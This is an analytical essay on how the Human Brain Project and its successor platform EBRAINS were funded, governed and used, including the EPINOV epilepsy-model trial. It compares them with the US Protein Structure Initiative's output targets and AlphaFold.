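People close to the mediation disagreed about how much had changed. Pipa and colleagues write that the project "responded in full" to the recommendations. In 2015, Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist who had served on the mediation committee, said in Science|Business' *€1B Human Brain Project back on track after Commission signs new contract* that the project had adopted much of the advice on governance, but that only a "minor-to-modest fraction" of the scientific advice had led to meaningful change. Alexandre Pouget of the University of Geneva added that the mediators had called the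 simulation effort "non-credible", and that the agreement did not make clear whether the project meant to rethink it.

Dayan spoke before the new phase began, so he could not have known about later reforms. His distinction is still useful because a board can vote to replace a committee, but agreeing on a short list of scientific objectives means telling some of the project's 112 institutions that their work is no longer a priority.

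### Six platforms and the move to EBRAINS

The six platforms opened in 2016 to researchers inside and outside the consortium. The table gives each platform's purpose and some of the progress the project reported for April 2016 to March 2018 in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*.

| Platform | Purpose | Progress by March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroinformatics | Organise brain data and atlases | A searchable catalogue of data, the KnowledgeGraph |
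| Brain simulation | Build and run models of brain circuits | Tools linking simulations to the catalogue |
| High-performance computing | Supply supercomputers and data storage | Services running at the first of several linked computing sites |
| Medical informatics | Analyse anonymised data from hospital patients | A new plan for installing the software, after an in-depth review |
| Neuromorphic computing | Provide hardware inspired by brain circuits | Two machines in routine use, and new chips with some ability to learn |
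| Neurorobotics | Connect brain models to simulated robots | A virtual version of an experiment on recovery from stroke |

The project had therefore delivered what its first grant specified, but its managers knew that the platforms might not suit anyone. In a 2015 presentation to funders, they warned that the needs of research had to drive the infrastructure, "or else there will be no users". They set up six co-design projects, in which neuroscientists worked with engineers on particular parts of the system. This was a sensible precaution against building something nobody wanted, but the scientists already belonged to the project, so their participation was not a strong test of demand outside it.

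The platforms also worked largely separately at first. Katrin Amunts, the Jülich neuroscientist who became the project's scientific research director, said in 2023 that they had been "rather independent" and that a project of this size has to learn as it goes. A researcher who wanted to build a model from atlas data and run it in a virtual robot needed three platforms to work together.

In January 2018 the project received another €50 million, half of it from the EU, for interactive supercomputing and data storage. *Despite scientific squabbles, the decade-long Human Brain Project benefited neuroscience collaboration* (Wang and Kreyer, 2023) dates the move from the project's own platforms to EBRAINS to the same year. Much of the merging took place in the final phase, from 2020 to 2023, when teams agreed on shared data standards and made their tools compatible. Managers also regrouped some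 teams around scientific problems instead of disciplines. In 2020 Amunts described EBRAINS as the technical platform for brain research across national borders. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Human Brain Project announces new phase* (2020) listed new projects with outside users as a main objective for the next three years.

The merger was incomplete near the project's end. Viktor Jirsa, a neuroscientist at Aix-Marseille University and a member of the project's board, said in 2023 that the robotics work still had "zero link" to the more clinical research.

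The project continued to simulate brains, but on a smaller scale or in less detail than Markram had promised. One team developed software that builds models of brain regions from microscope images, and used it to reconstruct part of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. The model contains about 5 million neurons, roughly 1/17,000 of the number in a human brain. Pipa and colleagues note that most researchers lack the resources to run large models at the level of cells. For whole brains, the project's scientists instead used population models, which represent the combined activity of many neurons with a few equations and need far less computing power.

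The best-known medical application uses models of the whole brain in this way. Jirsa's team combines a patient's brain scans with a mathematical model and simulates the patient's seizures to estimate where they begin, which could help surgeons decide what tissue to remove. In June 2019 the team started a clinical trial, EPINOV, which recruited 356 people with epilepsy at 11 French hospitals. The results had not appeared by July 2024, when Pipa and colleagues finished their assessment.

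### How much the project received

The Commission and other funders had talked of €1 billion over ten years, about half of it from the EU. The project received €607 million. Pipa and colleagues describe all of it as EU funding, but Scientific American attributes only €406 million to the EU.

The individual grants support the lower figure. The project's 2015 presentation listed EU grants of €54 million, €89 million, €88 million and €150 million for the four phases up to 2023. Nanowerk's *Human Brain Project receives 89 million euros from the European Commission* and Forschungszentrum Jülich's *The Human Brain Project has entered its third phase* (2018) reported the same sums for the second and third grants when the Commission awarded them. The four grants add up to €381 million, and the EU's €25 million for supercomputing brings the total to €406 million. The remaining €201 million presumably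 came from national governments and participating institutions.

On these figures, the EU provided about four-fifths of the €500 million expected from it, and everyone else provided about two-fifths of the amount expected from them. The mediators had warned in 2015 that national agencies were reluctant to become partners. The 2015 presentation had included a fifth EU grant, of €100 million for 2023 to 2025, but the project closed without it.

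### Whether the platform was a retreat

Wang and Kreyer write that the Human Brain Project first set out to simulate the entire human brain, then dropped that goal in the 2015 reorganisation and turned to building digital infrastructure. The project gave almost the opposite account on its closing page, where it quoted a 2012 summary of its goal, to "lay the technical foundation for a new model of ICT-based brain research", and declared that it had delivered.

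The documents in between show a more gradual change, with infrastructure present throughout and the simulated brain becoming less prominent. In September 2015, after the mediation, the project still told its funders that it would develop a "working simulation of the brain", although it described its next step as a move from platforms to a research infrastructure. In November 2016, Amunts, Ebell and colleagues wrote in *The Human Brain Project* that the project had adjusted its objectives after its first review to emphasise infrastructure "more explicitly". Its primary objective was now to build a European infrastructure for brain science. The report for 2016 to 2018 still mentioned emulating the brain's computational capabilities. For the last phase, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* listed seven objectives, with EBRAINS first. The closest to Markram's promise was a greater capacity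 to model activity in the human brain's networks.

The turn was therefore partly a retreat to something the project had already promised. The six platforms specified in the first grant agreement existed by 2016, but someone who had only heard Markram speak would reasonably have concluded by 2023 that the project had failed.

The later plan, however, went beyond the original promise in two ways. First, the infrastructure in the 2013 proposal was supposed to lead eventually to an emulated brain, whereas the final objectives treat it as worth having for whatever researchers choose to do with it. Second, the infrastructure was now meant to be permanent. The first grant paid for early versions of the platforms, but by March 2015 Markram himself was talking about a permanent facility, "a CERN for the brain", after the European particle physics laboratory. Amunts and colleagues acknowledged in 2016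 that the core project "was not conceived or funded to deliver a large-scale operational-grade research facility". They hoped that member countries would contribute the missing parts, so the project had expanded its most checkable promise without securing the money for it.

This resembles the goal displacement that Merton described, except that people noticed it. The reviewers, the board and the Commission all discussed the change, and Amunts and colleagues announced it in a journal.

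The outcome must still have seemed odd to some of the open letter's signatories. They had objected that a neuroscience project was turning into a computing project. Ad Aertsen, a neuroscientist at the University of Freiburg who signed the letter, wanted Europe to advance neuroscience "instead of IT development". The reforms restored cognitive neuroscience but also made computing infrastructure the project's first objective. They did more to address the complaint that the project had promised too much than the complaint about its purpose.

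### "Bits of the brain"

Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist at the French national research agency CNRS and a member of the project, had criticised it for years for overselling its goals. In 2023 he called its output "fragmented and mosaic-like". He admired some of the applications but thought nobody had connected the different scales of the brain or tackled the big problems.

Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist at the University of Göttingen, left the project after signing the open letter. The project's researchers had published more than 3,000 papers, but Wolf said he would have expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work and saw none. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who was never a member, blamed a lack of priorities. He said the project had no list of important and reasonable questions to answer, and that its goal was "basically" to understand the brain.

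Amunts has defended both the reorganisation and its results, saying in the Helmholtz Association's *Human Brain Project* that the restructuring had "served the project well". Her strongest example is the Human Brain Atlas, which she compares to Google Maps. It combines maps of about 200 brain structures, made from the brains of several dead donors to show how people differ. Researchers using it have identified six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They have also linked it to a database of gene activity to study the frontal cortex in depression. This work depended on a tool the project built, though it falls well short of the synthesis that Frégnac wanted.

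John Ngai of the US BRAIN Initiative also thought that the move to EBRAINS had produced a valuable tool. He said that similar platforms elsewhere lacked its scale and services. He also defended large projects that gather data without starting from a hypothesis, arguing that big science need not mean moonshots "when the steps toward major goals are uncertain". Ngai had no stake in EBRAINS, which gives his opinion of it more weight than Amunts's. But he runs a programme that builds tools, and his argument for large projects also supports that programme.

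The change may also have improved collaboration. The economists Wang and Kreyer studied the project's public online forum, where anyone could ask for help with its software or with programming problems in neuroscience. They collected every question and reply from July 2015 to March 2021, looked up who the users were, and recorded which problems were solved. The average thread received 3.7 replies, compared with 1.47 per question on Stack Overflow, a popular website for programmers. Questions about programming in the project's core research areas attracted more discussion and were resolved faster. Questions that drew in people from many countries led to livelier discussion but took longer to resolve.

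Members and outsiders behaved in much the same way on the forum, as did junior and senior researchers. The open letter had criticised the project as closed, and at least this part of it seems to have become open. However, the forum started several months after the board disbanded the executive committee, so the study has no earlier period for comparison and cannot show that the reorganisation improved collaboration. More replies don't necessarily indicate better collaboration either, since people may write more when a problem is hard.

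Frégnac and Wolf were asking whether neuroscientists understand the brain better, while Amunts and Ngai were mostly describing what researchers can now do, so both accounts can be accurate. Hansel's criticism is harder to reconcile with the defence because it concerns a choice the project could have made differently. The mediators had asked for concrete objectives, and a platform is one, but the project could also have named a few questions it expected the platform to help answer, as the US planners did in 2014.

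## EBRAINS: who uses the platform and who pays for it

Anyone can open a free account on EBRAINS, the platform that the Human Brain Project left behind in 2023, and use it to search for brain data, look up a region in an atlas or run a simulation. The platform's staff now have to keep it working on much less money than the project had, and persuade funders that other researchers' use of it is worth paying for.

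### From a search to a simulation

Most searches start in the Knowledge Graph, a catalogue of the platform's datasets, models and software. In their 2024 assessment of the project, Pipa and colleagues reported that the catalogue held 1,064 datasets and 225 pieces of software from 2,195 contributors. Before a dataset goes in, curators describe it in a standard format called openMINDS and link it to suitable analysis tools. This work is slow, but without it a search for hippocampus recordings could miss data from every laboratory that had labelled them differently.

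The atlas lets people search by location instead. In a three-dimensional viewer, they can pick a region of the human, monkey, rat or mouse brain and see which measurements researchers have made there. A companion program lets them do the same from a script, so that another laboratory can repeat the analysis. The atlas also shows boundaries that ordinary brain scans do not. For example, it divides the frontal pole, at the front of the brain, into two areas according to how their cells are arranged. When researchers used the atlas to compare the frontal pole in 73 people with depression and 73 without, the area nearer the midline, on the left side, distinguished the two groups best.

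Users choose simulation software according to how much detail they want. NEURON and Arbor model individual cells with their branches, NEST models large networks of simpler cells that send each other spikes, and The Virtual Brain models a whole brain as up to a few hundred connected populations of neurons. Large simulations can run at five supercomputing centres, in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Switzerland.

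### The epilepsy model from start to finish

The most advanced medical use of these tools is the Virtual Epileptic Patient, the personalised seizure model that Viktor Jirsa's team is testing in the EPINOV trial. About a third of people with epilepsy do not respond to drugs. Surgeons can sometimes stop the seizures by removing or destroying the tissue where they begin, but doctors must find it first. If scans and scalp recordings do not locate this tissue, doctors insert electrodes deep into the brain and record the patient's seizures. They cannot put electrodes everywhere, and a seizure may reach several regions so quickly that nobody can tell where it started. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Improving EPilepsy Surgery Management and progNOsis Using Virtual Epileptic Patient Software (VEP)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, surgery frees only about half of patients from seizures,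 and the rate has improved little in 50 years.

A recent review, *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy*, describes how the team builds the model:

1. An MRI scan shows the patient's anatomy, which the software divides into regions.
2. A second kind of scan, sensitive to the direction of nerve fibres, gives an estimate of how strongly the regions are connected.
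3. Each region gets a set of equations called the Epileptor, which can switch between normal activity and a seizure.
4. The software adjusts how easily each region tips into a seizure until the simulated seizures resemble the ones that the electrodes recorded.

The regions that tip into seizure most easily are the model's estimate of where the seizures begin. The team can then delete some of these regions from the model and run it again to see whether surgery there would stop the seizures.

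The fourth step relies on Bayesian inference, which gives the probability of each combination of settings in the light of the recordings:

P(settings | recordings) ∝ P(recordings | settings) × P(settings)

The first term on the right is higher when a combination of settings would produce seizures like the recorded ones. The second reflects how plausible that combination was before anyone looked at the recordings. Because the regions are connected, the software can also make estimates for regions that had no electrode. Surgeons need these estimates most, but they also depend most heavily on the equations and the estimated wiring being right.

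Jirsa's team uses EBRAINS mainly for its atlas. He told MedicalExpo's *Neuroscience* that the team fits each patient's data into the atlas's reference space, and that building a model takes about 48 hours, not counting the scans. Another review, *Multimodal artificial intelligence in epilepsy*, lists the need for heavy computing and high-quality data among the method's remaining difficulties.

The team first tried the model on 53 patients whose doctors had already decided where the seizures began. About 60 per cent of the regions the model picked out were also on the doctors' list. This is hard to interpret because doctors' lists are often wrong, which is one reason so many operations fail. The 25 patients who had gone on to have surgery provided a better test. Among those whose seizures had stopped, surgeons had left in place about 3 per cent of the regions the model picked out, compared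 with 41 per cent among those who still had seizures. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* explains that this is encouraging because the model may have identified tissue that the surgeons missed.

A less favorable explanation is that patients whose seizures involve many regions would be harder to cure, and surgeons would also leave more of their suspect tissue behind, even if the model was wrong about which regions mattered.

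The model's developers have had trouble testing it because nobody knows for certain where a real patient's seizures begin. In response, Dollomaja, Wang and colleagues (*Virtual epilepsy patient cohort*, 2025) created 30 simulated patients from the data of 30 real ones. The researchers know where a simulated patient's seizures begin, so they can check whether a method finds the right place. But a method's success on simulated patients would not show that real brains behave like the simulation.

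EPINOV is a much stronger test because it randomly assigns its 356 patients, aged 12 to 65, to two groups. Doctors see the model's estimate before deciding where to operate in one group, and plan the operation without it in the other. Random assignment should spread the difficult cases evenly between the groups, so they are unlikely to explain a difference in outcomes. However, everyone knows which group a patient is in, and the trial tests the model together with doctors' willingness to follow it. The two groups would do equally well if surgeons ignored a model that was right.

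The team has not yet published the trial's result. Jirsa told MedicalExpo that all the patients had been treated and the team was waiting to see who stayed seizure-free for a year. CORDIS's *Virtual tool for treating epilepsy* gave 2025 as the expected end of the trial, and in July 2024 Pipa and colleagues expected results within months. At a public session in December 2025, speakers presented two individual patients and what the organisers called preliminary insights. In one case, modelling suggested that a smaller operation could have stopped the seizures, though this cannot be checked in that patient. EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial* now gives late 2026 as the end of the evaluation phase, with the analysis to follow.

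Even with a good result, hospitals would not get the software straight away. VB-Tech, a start-up that grew out of the project, is developing a commercial version. Its chief executive, Jean-Marc Ferrier, said at the session that this version would need further clinical testing.

A good trial result would also be weak evidence of demand for EBRAINS. Jirsa, the model's scientific lead, is also the platform's chief science officer, so the platform's builders are using their own tools. His team had published personalised models of epilepsy by 2017, two years before EBRAINS launched. A good result would mean that the Human Brain Project's long investment in brain modelling had clearly benefited patients, and the atlas would deserve some of the credit, but the team might have achieved this without a shared platform.

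The connection with understanding the brain is even looser. Jirsa acknowledged to MedicalExpo that a digital twin (a computer model of a particular person's brain) cannot access a patient's thoughts, because "brain activation is not cognition".

### What the user figures measure

The Commission appointed five people to carry out the ten-year assessment. Gordon Pipa, Fiona Newell, Hilleke Hulshoff Pol and Michela Chiappalone work at universities in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands and Italy, and Aureli Soria-Frisch works for two neurotechnology companies in Barcelona. None of them worked for the project, and all had taken part in the Commission's regular reviews of it. They reached their conclusions by consensus, using policy documents, earlier reviews, the project's own reports and brochures, and interviews with people inside the consortium, including Katrin Amunts. They do not mention a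 survey of EBRAINS users in their account of their methods.

According to the panel, EBRAINS had about 160 tools and 8,475 users from about 1,500 institutions by September 2023. The number of users later passed 10,000. The Human Brain Project had only 155 partners, so many of the 1,500 institutions must have been outside it, which is evidence of interest beyond the people who built the platform.

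The institution count is weaker evidence of use, because a university counts as one institution whether a whole department relies on EBRAINS or one student looked at it once. Pipa and colleagues describe the 8,475 as "returning users" in their summary, but later warn that the figures may be biased because they do not separate out people who logged in only once. They also note that the exact number of users outside the consortium is missing. They mention only in passing that about 1,500 people a month were using the human brain atlas in 2024, which is a more useful figure.

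The count of accounts can also be too low, because it would miss people who get the platform's tools elsewhere. Simon McMullan, a neuroscientist at Macquarie University in Australia, told The Scientist in 2026 that he uses many of the tools but gets them through a different website, funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Outside users like him are the ones EBRAINS most needs to be able to show its funders.

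The project exceeded its targets on nine of the 15 performance indicators it had set itself. Pipa and colleagues highlight the number of institutions that used EBRAINS and the number that contributed data and models to it. They do not list all 15 indicators or give the results for the other six. Of the four links between a tool and a mission, the indicators they describe cover only use, or the supply of material for others to use. Delivery, another of the four, is also fairly well documented, because the tools exist and have an average readiness of 7 on a scale where 9 means proven in everyday operation.

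To judge the platform, a funder would want to know what people outside the project had discovered with EBRAINS that they could not easily have discovered without it. The assessment gives no count of such findings. Besides the project's roughly 3,000 papers, it lists 12 granted patents and 12 start-ups, but all of these came from a research programme that spent hundreds of millions of euros on science as well as on infrastructure.

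The panel wrote that the project had made a significant contribution to understanding the brain's structures and mechanisms, and that the human brain "is still not fully understood" and remains one of the most challenging research questions. Both statements about the mission are reasonable, but neither depends on how many people use the platform.

After ten years, the panel found the relationship between the robotics work and EBRAINS "still not clear", which limited what the platform could do for real-world applications. Few of the learning methods the project had developed for AI had reached the platform. Studies of cognition had produced no major breakthroughs in the early years, which the panel blamed mainly on a failure to use the project's infrastructure.

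The Medical Informatics Platform is designed to let hospitals in many countries take part without handing over their patients' records, so its software analyses the data at each hospital. This is a sensible response to European privacy law, but it is complicated to set up, and Pipa and colleagues found that use of the platform "has remained limited". They thought a later, smaller service for recordings from electrodes inside the brain was working better. It handles one kind of data, for people who already know what they want to do with it.

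### Paying for upkeep

In March 2023, six months before the Human Brain Project ended, the Commission refused an application for €38 million to continue EBRAINS. A later application succeeded, and a grant for the same amount began in January 2024. EBRAINS reported that the grant went to 59 institutions in 16 countries, an average of about €640,000 each. Spread over three years, it comes to less than €13 million a year, about a fifth of what the Human Brain Project had received annually.

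The refusal came even though EBRAINS already had a form of official backing. Since 2021 it had been on the roadmap of the European Strategy Forum on Research Infrastructures (ESFRI), which lists facilities that European governments consider strategically important. Pipa and colleagues write that this listing "ensures sustainable access for researchers", but it did not guarantee the next grant.

The grant has paid for much of the routine work that a platform needs. By June 2025, according to CORDIS's *EBRAINS 2.0*, the partners had written a handbook of more than 100 guides and were building a software package to make all the tools install and run together. They had also updated the atlases, listed 12 ready-to-run models, and begun usability tests of several new tools. The same report describes EBRAINS as "characterized by its user-friendliness", which was perhaps premature because those tests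 were still under way.

The next large sum is a €32 million call that closed on 16 June 2026, and EBRAINS's leaders had said they would apply. According to the European Research Executive Agency's *RIs services to support health research, accelerate the green transition*, applicants will hear the result in October 2026, with a grant agreement in February 2027 and work starting that June. Neither the agency nor EBRAINS appeared to have announced a result by early October. Pipa and colleagues say the present grant ends in 2026, so even if its application succeeds, EBRAINS would need other money for at least five months unless the Commission extends that grant.

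CORDIS's *Implementing digital services to empower neuroscience research for health* lists the activities that every proposal must cover. The first is operating the existing services. The others include adding AI tools, creating a new platform for brain-inspired AI, training users, and showing that services can move beyond "academic prototypes" and serve companies and hospitals. An applicant therefore cannot ask for €32 million just to keep EBRAINS working. Each round of funding for upkeep also requires the partners to build more, which adds to the upkeep needed later.

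A permanent legal body might ease this. EBRAINS is a non-profit association in Brussels, funded by fees from its national members and by temporary EU projects. A separate EU-funded project is preparing to turn it into a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that lets several countries run a digital service jointly. According to CORDIS, the plan covers a preparatory phase from 2025 to 2028 and normal operation from 2029 to 2036, and includes estimating the infrastructure's costs and securing "legally binding commitments". The new legal form would change who can sign contracts, but EBRAINS will be secure only if governments commit to paying its ordinary running costs, even in years when there is nothing new to announce.

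### The 2026 roadmap

In spring 2026 EBRAINS held a two-day meeting to plan its next ten years. It had invited neuroscientists everywhere to suggest what it should do, and attendees considered 139 proposals. Jirsa told The Scientist that nobody in neuroscience had tried this before. By contrast, one man's idea of a simulated brain had set the direction of the Human Brain Project when it began.

EBRAINS has no single goal of its own, and so far it has concentrated on giving other neuroscientists what they need. The Scientist paraphrased Jirsa as conceding that this makes neuroscience easier to do but that the benefits are "less obvious to funders". A simulated brain was easy to explain to a government, even if nobody could build it. A well-curated catalogue is much more achievable, but its benefits are spread across papers by other people, who may not mention it.

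Ingvild Bjerke, a neuroscientist at Pennsylvania State University, makes atlases of the developing brain and finds them easier to use, for herself and others, because they fit into EBRAINS's tools. She wanted the platform to show how often people open and download each dataset, so that those who share data can prove it helped somebody. EBRAINS had launched a new metrics system by mid-2025, but evidently it did not yet give her these counts. Download counts would show which datasets to follow up, but would not prove that the data had led to findings.

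The users' main complaint was that the parts do not fit together well enough. McMullan thought the platform's real promise was smooth data sharing, but said, "I don't think it's there yet." Alper Yegenoglu, who works on brain-inspired robotics at Paderborn University and helps with the platform's teaching, said its simulators cover everything from chemistry to the whole brain, but moving from one level to another takes a lot of effort. The Human Brain Project's researchers had the same difficulty with its six separate platforms. The catalogue has grown to more than 280 tools and software packages, only some of them fully integrated, and every addition gives the engineers more to connect.

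Kris Bouchard of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, however, thought that EBRAINS's willingness to include tools and data from outside Europe was one of its great strengths. He helps run Neurodata Without Borders, a shared format for recordings of brain activity, and EBRAINS offers a tool that displays files in that format. Laboratories that already use the format can therefore try the platform with less preparation.

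The people at the meeting split roughly evenly over whether EBRAINS should put clinical benefits ahead of basic brain science. Jirsa rejected the choice, arguing that "to be able to generate clinical translation, you must have understanding". His argument has some merit, but his own model may help surgeons without anyone learning how the brain thinks. Hospitals need the platform to provide certified software, secure records and someone to call when a service fails, whereas many researchers would be happy with better links between the tools they already have.

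Funding may decide the outcome before neuroscientists settle the argument, since the terms of the €32 million call already favour health and industry. One proposal at the meeting was to charge companies and hospitals for using the platform's data and tools, and Jirsa said that EBRAINS must consider it. Paying customers would be a clearer sign of demand than free accounts, but they would also have a claim on the engineers' time that a doctoral student who needs help with an error message does not have.

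Amunts, now joint chief executive of EBRAINS, said that the €32 million clearly could not cover everything and that her team would also look for national and international money. The work already falls into eight packages, from atlases and medical data to supercomputing and administration. Jirsa described the debate as a choice between a cathedral, with one highly visible purpose, and a bazaar that supports many small ones, and said that EBRAINS had to be both. On its present budget, EBRAINS will struggle to fund a single highly visible purpose, and users' complaints suggest that its support for the many small ones needs work first.

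## The Protein Structure Initiative: a programme that met its count

EBRAINS's leaders have found it hard to show funders what the platform achieves. This was easier for the managers of the Protein Structure Initiative (PSI), because their main deliverable was a number of protein structures. From 2000 to 2015, the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of NIH, paid laboratories to work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins in bulk. For most of that time, it judged the laboratories largely by how many structures they solved and how unfamiliar the proteins were.

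A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. Chemists can also use the shape to design drugs. For example, the structure of an HIV enzyme led to the first protease inhibitors (Science, 2008). By the late 1990s, genome projects were revealing protein sequences much faster than anyone could determine the shapes. The initiative's long-range goal was to make the structures of most proteins "easily obtainable" from their DNA sequences (NIGMS, 2007).

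### One structure for each family

Proteins with similar sequences usually fold in similar ways, so biologists group them into families. Once a laboratory has solved the structure of one member, modellers can use it as a template for the others, a technique called homology modelling. PSI's planners therefore wanted a structure from as many families as possible, rather than from every protein, and gave priority to the largest families that had no solved structure.

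*The Sorcerer II Global Ocean Sampling Expedition*, a survey of genes from ocean microbes, shows why the Protein Structure Initiative preferred large families. In March 2005, only 36 per cent of the 7,677 families in a standard catalogue had a member with a known structure, yet researchers could use those structures to infer the general shape of about 51 per cent of the proteins then known from bacteria and similar microbes.

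Solving even one protein structure had been slow. In the early 1990s Andrzej Joachimiak, who later led one of PSI's large centres, spent more than two years with six colleagues on a large protein called GroEL. To solve a structure, researchers put the protein's gene into microbes, which make the protein. They purify and crystallise it, fire X-rays at the crystals, and calculate the position of each atom from how the rays scatter. PSI's centres automated nearly all these steps, using robots to purify and crystallise the proteins and software to process the X-ray data. In 2008 Joachimiak estimated that a protein as difficult as GroEL would take about two months.

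Many proteins still failed at some stage. Michalska and Joachimiak (2021), in *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank*, acknowledge that the pipelines' success rate "was not very high". A centre could make up for this by trying many candidates, but its output was then skewed towards proteins that were easy to make and crystallise. A centre that wanted to raise its count had little reason to persist with a difficult protein.

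### What the programme cost and produced

The programme had three phases. The costs below come from NIGMS's *Report of the Protein Structure Initiative Assessment Panel* and, for the last phase, Technology Networks' *NIH Grants Will Advance Studies of the Form and Function of Proteins*. The running totals of structures come from Michalska and Joachimiak.

| Phase | Main purpose | Cost | Structures solved by the end |
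|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-1, 2000–2005 | Build and test the pipelines | $341 million | Over 1,100 |
| PSI-2, 2005–2010 | Solve unfamiliar structures in bulk | $425 million (projected) | Over 4,800 |
| PSI:Biology, 2010–2015 | Solve structures that biologists needed | Up to $290 million | Over 9,400 |

The final total is doubtful. Michalska and Joachimiak also list the world's 20 most productive centres and programmes. The 12 they describe as PSI-funded solved only about 6,900 structures in total. Smaller centres can hardly account for the other 2,500, since no centre outside the list had solved more than 52. If the laboratories received all the money in the table, PSI cost a little over $1 billion, or roughly $110,000 to $150,000 per structure, including methods development.

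PSI's supporters told Science in 2008 that the cost of a structure had fallen from about $250,000 in 2000 to $66,000. A few months earlier, the assessment panel had put it at nearly $100,000. The supporters were probably counting only the four large production centres. According to Jeremy Berg, then the director of NIGMS, these cost about $40 million a year, out of $65 million for all 14 of PSI's centres.

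Whether PSI met its count depends on which target is used. NIGMS (2003) expected each large centre in the second phase to solve at least 200 unique structures a year. A structure was unique if the protein's sequence was less than 30 per cent identical to that of any protein with a known structure. In 2008 the large centres fell short, averaging 135 structures a year, unique or not. But by then the official goal was simply to increase the number of families with a known structure, and the panel thought progress towards it was excellent. By the panel's measure, 71 per cent of the protein chains that PSI had solved were novel, compared with 16 per cent of those solved outside the large centres.

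### Structures nobody had asked for

Gregory Petsko, a crystallographer at Brandeis University, did not think the count was worth meeting. In *An idea whose time has gone* (2007), he argued that a structure has value when it is part of a larger effort to understand what a protein does. Even an important protein's structure can mislead researchers if it shows the wrong form. When Novartis was developing the leukaemia drug Gleevec, the only known structure of the drug's target showed its open form, but Gleevec binds to the closed form.

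Petsko also thought the plan for modelling the remaining proteins would fail. PSI aimed for most proteins to share at least about 30 per cent sequence identity with a solved structure, but he considered homology models inaccurate below about 50 per cent. The assessment panel thought drug designers needed an even closer match, because details such as the shape of a binding site start to diverge below about 80 per cent. A family could therefore count as covered even if most of its members were too different from the template for a chemist to use their models. Making those models accurate enough would take many more structures than PSI had planned.

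The panel of nine scientists that NIGMS had asked to review the programme in 2007 praised the pipelines but called the concepts behind them "seriously flawed". It argued mainly that the work had no end, because sequencing projects kept finding new families. A recent analysis had sorted known protein sequences into about 300,000 clusters. The panel roughly estimated that researchers had a structure for about 10,000 of these and that PSI had supplied about 15 per cent of those structures, so seven years of work had covered less than 1 per cent of the clusters.

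Berg replied that most of the new families had only one or a few known members, and that most new sequences belonged to families biologists already knew. The panel's count of families gave a family of three proteins the same weight as one of several thousand. Berg's count of proteins was closer to the goal in the mission statement.

Later evidence partly supports him. In *Trends in structural coverage of the protein universe*, Khafizov, Madrid-Aliste and colleagues (2014) measured the share of the length of known proteins that had a structure or a reliable model. That share rose from 30 to 40 per cent in ten years, even as the number of known sequences grew rapidly. They expected that within another 15 years it would reach about 55 per cent, the level they thought necessary for significant insight into what proteins do. So PSI's method was working, but much too slowly to model most proteins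 during the life of the programme. Steven Almo, a co-author, led a PSI centre.

The panel also criticised PSI because few biologists used its structures. PSI's centres placed them promptly in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive where laboratories worldwide deposit protein structures, but usually without an accompanying paper. Most biologists did not search the archive, and many would not have known how to interpret its contents. A central website for PSI's results and a store for its biological materials opened only in 2008. Janet Smith, who chaired the panel, told Science that researchers had begun using the human genome data at once, and nobody had needed to ask whether that project was worthwhile.

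Outside laboratories adopted many of PSI's methods, especially for collecting and processing X-ray data, and even some of the programme's harshest critics valued them. The work on the structures themselves came close to goal displacement. The committee that chose targets included no cell biologists or geneticists, and the centres had little incentive to follow up an interesting protein once they had counted it.

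A programme could pursue both novelty and usefulness. The Structural Genomics Consortium, a public-private partnership, chose proteins for their medical relevance and still contributed 20.5 per cent of the novel structures released in 2008, according to *SGC* (Lee, Atienza-Herrero and colleagues, 2009).

A structure that nobody wanted can also matter later. *The evolution of structural genomics* (Standley, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from Protein 3000, a similar programme in Japan. In 2008 immunologists found that mice without the gene *Zc3h12a* developed severe immune disease, but they did not know what its protein did. Standley compared part of the protein's sequence with known structures and found a weak match to a bacterial protein of unknown function that Protein 3000 had studied. The amino acids that the two proteins shared formed a tight cluster, like the active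 site of enzymes that cut RNA. Experiments then showed that the mouse protein does cut RNA. Researchers have since found that suppressing this protein in immune cells helps those cells attack tumours. Protein 3000 would probably have skipped the bacterial protein if it had studied only proteins that biologists already cared about.

### Biologists choose the targets

In 2010 NIGMS began the PSI:Biology phase, in which the production centres worked with biologists on proteins the biologists considered important. One partnership, on natural products, led to 68 structures and 38 peer-reviewed papers. Almo's group turned to proteins of the immune system, looking for possible drugs and drug targets.

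NIGMS announced in September 2013 that it would wind the programme down. According to Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax*, the institute's advisory council had concluded that PSI was successful but had run its course. Federal cuts had reduced NIH's budget by 5 per cent that year, and NIH was rejecting more than 80 per cent of grant applications. Jon Lorsch, the institute's new director, wanted to prioritise research that scientists proposed themselves. Petsko was thrilled that the programme was closing, while Almo was disappointed because its new phase was just becoming productive.

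In 2007 Petsko calculated that PSI's money could support 100 to 200 individual grants. Berg pointed out the following year that the money would return to the institute's general budget if PSI ended, so not all of it would go to structural biologists. He estimated that individual grants in structural biology would rise from 6.3 per cent of that budget to perhaps 6.7 per cent, and PSI's own scientists would then compete for them.

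The programme's methods stayed in use after it ended. NIH's infectious disease institute had started two similar centres in 2007, and outside researchers nominated more than half of the proteins whose structures the centres solved. By spring 2021 the centres had contributed about a tenth of the more than 1,200 structures scientists had determined for the virus that causes COVID-19. Between 2003 and 2007, scientists produced only about 20 for the original SARS virus.

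### What AlphaFold owes to structural genomics

In 2020, five years after PSI ended, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 competed in CASP, a contest to predict unpublished protein structures, and was far more accurate than earlier programs. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* describes a public collection of more than 214 million predictions. Biologists can now look up a predicted shape for most known proteins, which is very nearly what NIGMS set out to achieve. The predictions are less reliable for some kinds of protein, such as antibodies.

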